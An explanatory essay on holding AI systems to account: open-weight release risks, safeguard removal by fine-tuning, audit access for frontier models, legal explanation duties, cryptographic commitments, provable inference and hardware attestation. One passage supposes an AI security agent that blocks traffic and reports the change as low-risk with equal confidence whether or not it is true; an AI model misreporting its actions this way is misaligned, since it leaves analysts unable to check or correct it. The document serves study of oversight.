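Research from 2025 suggests that developers can measure the danger of releasing a model and sometimes reduce it. Before OpenAI published its GPT-OSS models, it trained a version to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. This version did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already offered, and added little to what existing open-weight models could do. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to make safeguards harder to remove by filtering texts related to biological threats out of a model's training data.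 The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added afterwards. But they could still use dangerous information included in a prompt.

Hall and colleagues compare the debate over opening AI models to older debates about encrypted messaging. Criminals use encrypted messaging, but so do journalists and dissidents, and security researchers have overwhelmingly supported developing it. Hall and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is limited and that whether openness helps defenders or attackers depends on context.

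The case for open weights is good when the model adds little to what attackers can already do, because outsiders can find biases and other faults while few people gain a dangerous new ability. The case is much weaker for a model like Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit flaws in software faster than volunteers can repair them. Releasing its weights would have permanently given attackers the same tool. But keeping it closed also hindered defenders, because companies without access couldn't use it to check their own code, as Cal.com's chief executive complained.

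### What security analysts need from AI tools

Many analysts use AI to detect attacks, and they need to know whether to believe its alerts. Dykstra (2026), in *Accountable partial understanding*, argues that attackers have an advantage when nobody fully understands a system. The defender has to worry about the whole system, while an attacker needs only one gap that the defender missed. An AI tool can make this worse by giving a fluent explanation that the analyst accepts in place of evidence.

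Suppose an AI agent detects unusual traffic, decides that it is an attack and blocks the address it came from. It may report that the change is low-risk, and it will probably sound equally sure whether or not that is true. Dykstra lists six things that people need in order to stay accountable for a system they only partly understand. In this case, the analyst would need:

- a clear limit on what the agent may do, and the assumptions behind its decision, such as that no customer uses the address;
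- the traffic records themselves, so that the analyst can check the agent's claim;
- the name of the person responsible for the decision;
- a list of what the agent didn't check or couldn't determine;
- a way to reverse the block;
- a fresh assessment if the facts change, for example if a customer later takes over the address.

Dykstra, who works at the defense contractor RTX BBN Technologies, bases this on an analysis of security practice and a few examples, so it is better evidence of what analysts should ask for than of what most of them do ask for. None of the six requires the analyst to see the model's parameters. The vendor could provide the traffic records and an undo button while keeping the model closed. If an open-weight tool lacked them, the analyst would have only the agent's statement that the change was safe.

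## Who should be shown what, and what can be proved without showing it?

People other than security analysts can also hold a system to account without seeing all of its workings. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a computer's decisions are fair. What people should see depends on what they have to check, and companies can now prove some facts about a secret system without showing it to anyone.

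### A lottery with public code

The US Diversity Visa Lottery uses a computer to choose at random who may apply for a limited number of visas. Suppose the government publishes the program, and experts confirm that it gives every entrant an equal chance. An official could still run it repeatedly and keep a draw in which a friend wins. If one entrant in 100 wins, this takes about 100 runs on average. A draw in which three particular friends all win takes about a million runs, which a computer might manage in minutes. Nobody could tell from the list of winners, because an honest draw could have produced the same list.

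Whoever controls the computer can rewrite its records, so the records don't settle the matter. Entrants also can't tell whether the published program is the one the government ran.

Source code reveals even less about a machine-learning system, because it contains the learning method, not the rule the system learned. Rice's theorem also shows that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's behavior has a given property. People can still establish particular facts about particular programs, especially if the programmers planned for it. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short summary of the same work, suggests that policymakers think in terms of "invariants", facts about a system that hold whatever its input. Designers can then ensure that overseers can verify those facts, even if the rest of the system stays secret.

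Secrecy is sometimes reasonable. A tax office that published its exact method for choosing whom to audit would help people cheat. An honest taxpayer mainly wants to know that no official picked them out on a whim. Kroll and colleagues call this minimum standard "procedural regularity". It has four parts:

- The office uses the same rule for every decision.
- It fixes and records the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect.
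- The rule and the inputs are enough to reproduce each decision.
- No interested party controls any random inputs.

A foolish or cruel rule can meet all four conditions, as Kroll and colleagues acknowledge.

### Four audiences

| Audience | What they have to decide | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Users, such as a doctor | Whether to accept this output | Results on similar patients, known weaknesses, evidence the doctor can check |
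| People affected, such as a rejected borrower | Whether to appeal, and what to change | The facts the lender used, what would have changed the result, a way to correct mistakes |
| Auditors | Whether the company's claims are true | The model, its data, internal test results, interviews with staff, and time |
| The public | Whether to allow the system, and under what rules | The company's policies, reports of accidents, auditors' findings and who paid for them |

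Doctors and borrowers mostly need intelligibility, and only for the case in front of them. Auditors need openness, because they have the skills to interpret raw material. The public needs conclusions it can read and some reason to believe the people who reached them.

Showing everyone what auditors need would expose borrowers' finances. But auditors who saw only the letter to one rejected borrower couldn't tell whether it was true. Borrowers also can't do the auditors' job by each checking their own case. Kroll and colleagues point out that discrimination can be detected only by comparing people, and that someone who benefits from a broken rule is unlikely to complain.

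### What the law requires

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this duty. The company has to explain intelligibly which of the customer's data it used and how.

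The court suggested that a company might only need to tell customers how far different data would have changed the result. The company can check this by running the model again with different data, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the regulator or the court, which decides how much the customer may see.

The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, add further duties. As of December 2026, the main rules are:

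| Rule | In force | What it requires | Openness or intelligibility? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | An explanation for people affected by a fully automated decision | Intelligibility |
| AI Act: chatbots and deepfakes | Since August 2, 2026 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI or looking at its output | Openness about the use of AI, not about how it works |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Since August 2, 2025 | A public summary of the training data, and technical documents for regulators and for businesses that build on the model | Openness, mostly to specialists |
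| AI Act: high-risk systems | From December 2, 2027 | Design and instructions that let the organizations using a system interpret its output | Intelligibility |
| AI Act: right to an explanation | Depends on the high-risk rules | A clear account of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, for people it harms | Intelligibility |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Published safety policies and a report on each new frontier model from the largest developers | Openness about the company's practices |

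"High-risk" uses include credit scoring and decisions about welfare benefits. The rules for these uses were due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them. The right to an explanation is in a part of the Act that already applies, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so a rejected borrower can't yet rely on it and has to use the GDPR.

SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. It doesn't entitle anyone to an explanation of a particular output. None of these laws requires a company to publish its model's parameters.

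### What auditors of frontier models get

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) lists grey-box access as typical for trusted outside auditors and grey- or white-box access as typical for regulators. Auditors of frontier models often get less. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (January 2026) notes that developers can limit auditors' time and information as well as their access to the model, and reports that auditors usually had days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

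Companies that sign an EU code of practice are expected to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't specify what counts as appropriate. The paper suggests black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for models with significantly greater abilities, and white-box access for the largest jumps in ability. Evaluators would get more information at each level.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026, adds that developers usually set the terms in private contracts and can influence an audit's timing, scope and publication. It proposes four levels of assurance. The first is the best current practice, and at the fourth, auditors could rule out any important deception by the company. The third and fourth aren't yet feasible. The paper also warns that a company may change its system so much that an audit becomes misleading within days or weeks.

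Anthropic has since given one group of auditors much deeper access. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worked in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or competitors, so the company shows it to outside experts and has them publish their conclusions.

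METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks on the work, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which included the computing power used in training, test scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future model.

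METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the pace were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

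Readers can examine part of the argument. Scores on a combined measure of ability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or 1.4 times as fast if METR included other companies' models. Readers have to trust METR for the rest. Its agreement with Anthropic helps, because it allowed METR to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR also published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

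METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but other experts can't offer theirs because they can't see it. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, who thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, but outsiders can't repeat METR's analysis of the redacted data. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would let a second group examine the evidence without giving it to competitors.

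### Making a choice that nobody can change later

Some questions don't require a trusted auditor at all. The lottery official can prevent suspicion with a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The official puts the secret, together with a long random number, through a hash, a scrambling function like the one NIST used for its elliptic curves:

commitment = hash(secret, random number)

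The official publishes the result, which reveals nothing useful about the secret. Later, the official publishes the secret and the random number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. Finding a different secret that gives the same result is practically impossible. Without the random number, someone who knew that the secret was a whole-number cutoff from 0 to 1,000 could hash all 1,001 possibilities and see which one matched.

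An honest lottery could then work as follows:

1. The office closes entries and publishes a commitment to the numbered list of entrants and to a secret number, s.
2. People with no stake in the result roll dice in public to produce another number, p.
3. The program hashes s and p together and uses the result as the starting point for the draw.
4. The office opens the commitment, and anyone can repeat the draw.

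The official can't choose the winners, because p doesn't exist when the office commits to s. Running the program again gives the same winners. Entrants can't predict the result either, since they don't know s until afterwards. If the office dislikes the result and refuses to open the commitment, everyone will notice.

This proves that the office didn't alter its list or number after seeing the dice, but not that the dice were fair or that the people on the list exist. Step 4 also makes the list public, although entrants may want to keep their applications private.

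### Proving which model gave an answer

A zero-knowledge proof can solve the privacy problem because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office could prove that it ran the published program correctly on the list it committed to, without revealing the list. An AI company could also prove that a particular secret model produced a particular answer.

Such proofs are useful because checking a calculation can take far less work than repeating it. Suppose a program multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and reports the result as C. Doing this again by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead pick a random column of 1,000 numbers, r, and test whether

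A × (B × r) = C × r

A claimed matrix product can be checked without redoing the whole multiplication. Suppose A and B are 1,000-by-1,000 matrices and C is claimed to be their product. Computing AB by the standard method takes a billion multiplications. A checker can instead choose a vector r of random numbers from a large range and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes only three million. If even one entry in C is wrong, the two results will almost certainly differ. Proofs about neural networks, whose computation consists largely of such multiplications, use similar random checks, along with further steps that keep the parameters hidden.

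Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve. The provider first publishes a commitment to its model's parameters. After the model answers a prompt as usual, a separate program, the prover, produces a proof that the committed parameters turn this prompt into this answer. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment.

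In February 2026, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still called such proofs infeasible for large models. By November, FlashProve worked on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of which are active for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the costs:

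| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing a proof | About 110 tokens per second on one high-end chip |
| Size of the proof for a 1,024-token request | About 19 megabytes |
| Checking that proof | 17 to 21 seconds on an ordinary processor |
| Computing power compared with running the model normally | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |

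Few customers would pay 72 times as much to have every answer proved, but a provider could prove a random sample. Proving one answer in 1,000 would add about 7% to its computing costs. If the provider secretly used a cheaper model for 5% of its answers, 100 random checks would have a 99.4% chance of catching it. They would probably miss a single altered answer among 100,000, so a customer with one very important question should pay for a proof of that answer.

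These proofs could make audits more useful. Auditors can't normally confirm that the model they tested is the one customers get. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* warns that providers' unannounced updates can also prevent investigators from reproducing an incident. With FlashProve, auditors could publish the commitment of the model they tested, and a hospital could then check that the answers it receives came from that model.

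However, a proof that the stated model ran doesn't show that the model is good. A lender could commit to a biased model and then prove that this model rejected an applicant. The proof also doesn't cover what happens before or after the model runs. If someone gave the model the wrong income for the applicant, the proof would still be valid.

Another kind of proof concerns a model's quality. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* describes how a developer can prove that a model with secret parameters reached a stated score for accuracy or fairness on a public set of test cases, so customers don't have to take the developer's word for it. But a developer that trained its model on the test cases could prove an excellent score even though the model might do badly on new cases.

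People also have to trust the proof system. FlashProve's designers wrote a machine-checked proof that its method is sound, but Pogorelec reports that they don't promise that the paper, the formal version and the working code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

### Trusted chips and public logs

Hardware attestation is a cheaper way to show what a computer is running. It relies on a chip instead of a mathematical proof:

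1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. When the computer starts, the chip hashes the software and signs the result.
3. The customer's device checks the signature and looks for the hash on a list of approved software.
4. If the hash is on the list, the device sends its data in a form that only that computer can decrypt.

The provider can keep this list in a public log where each entry includes a hash of the previous one. If the provider altered an old entry, every later hash would change, and anyone who had kept a copy of the latest hash would notice. Apple announced such a service, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024, and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. The chip runs the software normally, so the overhead is far less than 72-fold.

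The weakness is that customers have to trust more people. The manufacturer could make a faulty chip or leak its signing keys, and someone with physical access to the computer may be able to tamper with it. Whoever approves the software also has great power. Anthropic says that in its own design for protecting customers' data, the decision to trust a computer ultimately rests with the server that hands out decryption keys. If the company runs that server, customers still rely on the company. Anthropic is exploring having other organizations check the software and run their own key servers.

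A log also doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the software. If the software contains a flaw like Heartbleed, the chip will correctly confirm that the computer is running the flawed version.

### A glass box around a closed system

None of these methods tests whether the decisions are acceptable. *Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to test this for systems whose workings are hidden. Its "glass box" is a set of visible, understandable rules about a system's inputs and outputs. The system itself can remain a black box.

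The method has two stages. In the first, people translate a value such as fairness or privacy into norms, and the norms into requirements that a computer can check. For a system that decides on mortgages, they might agree that it respects customers' privacy if it uses only information that the tax agency already has. The requirement is then that no other data enter the system. In the second stage, a monitor checks the inputs and outputs and reports any violation.

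Some requirements are easier to check than others. If the bank must grant any mortgage below a set share of the applicant's means, the monitor can check each application separately. To check that similar applicants get the same treatment, the monitor needs records of many applications and a definition of "similar". The rules also need the right level of detail, because crude rules may forbid acceptable decisions and overly specific ones prevent the bank from adapting its system to new conditions.

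Aler Tubella and colleagues say that a system that stays within the box is guaranteed to adhere to the value. This guarantee covers only the value as the norms define it. The tax agency knows where people live, so a mortgage system could obey the privacy rule and still use addresses to discriminate against an ethnic group. Monitoring also detects violations only in decisions the system has already made, whereas a formal proof, where possible, covers future decisions too.

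The greatest difficulty is agreeing on which standard a system should meet. ProPublica judged COMPAS unfair by comparing its false alarms for black and white defendants. Vadlamani and colleagues recount that the developer used the same data to argue that the system was fair by another standard, calibration, under which a given score should mean the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any race. With a zero-knowledge proof, the developer could show that its secret formula met the calibration standard on those records, but a court would still have to decide whether that was the right standard.
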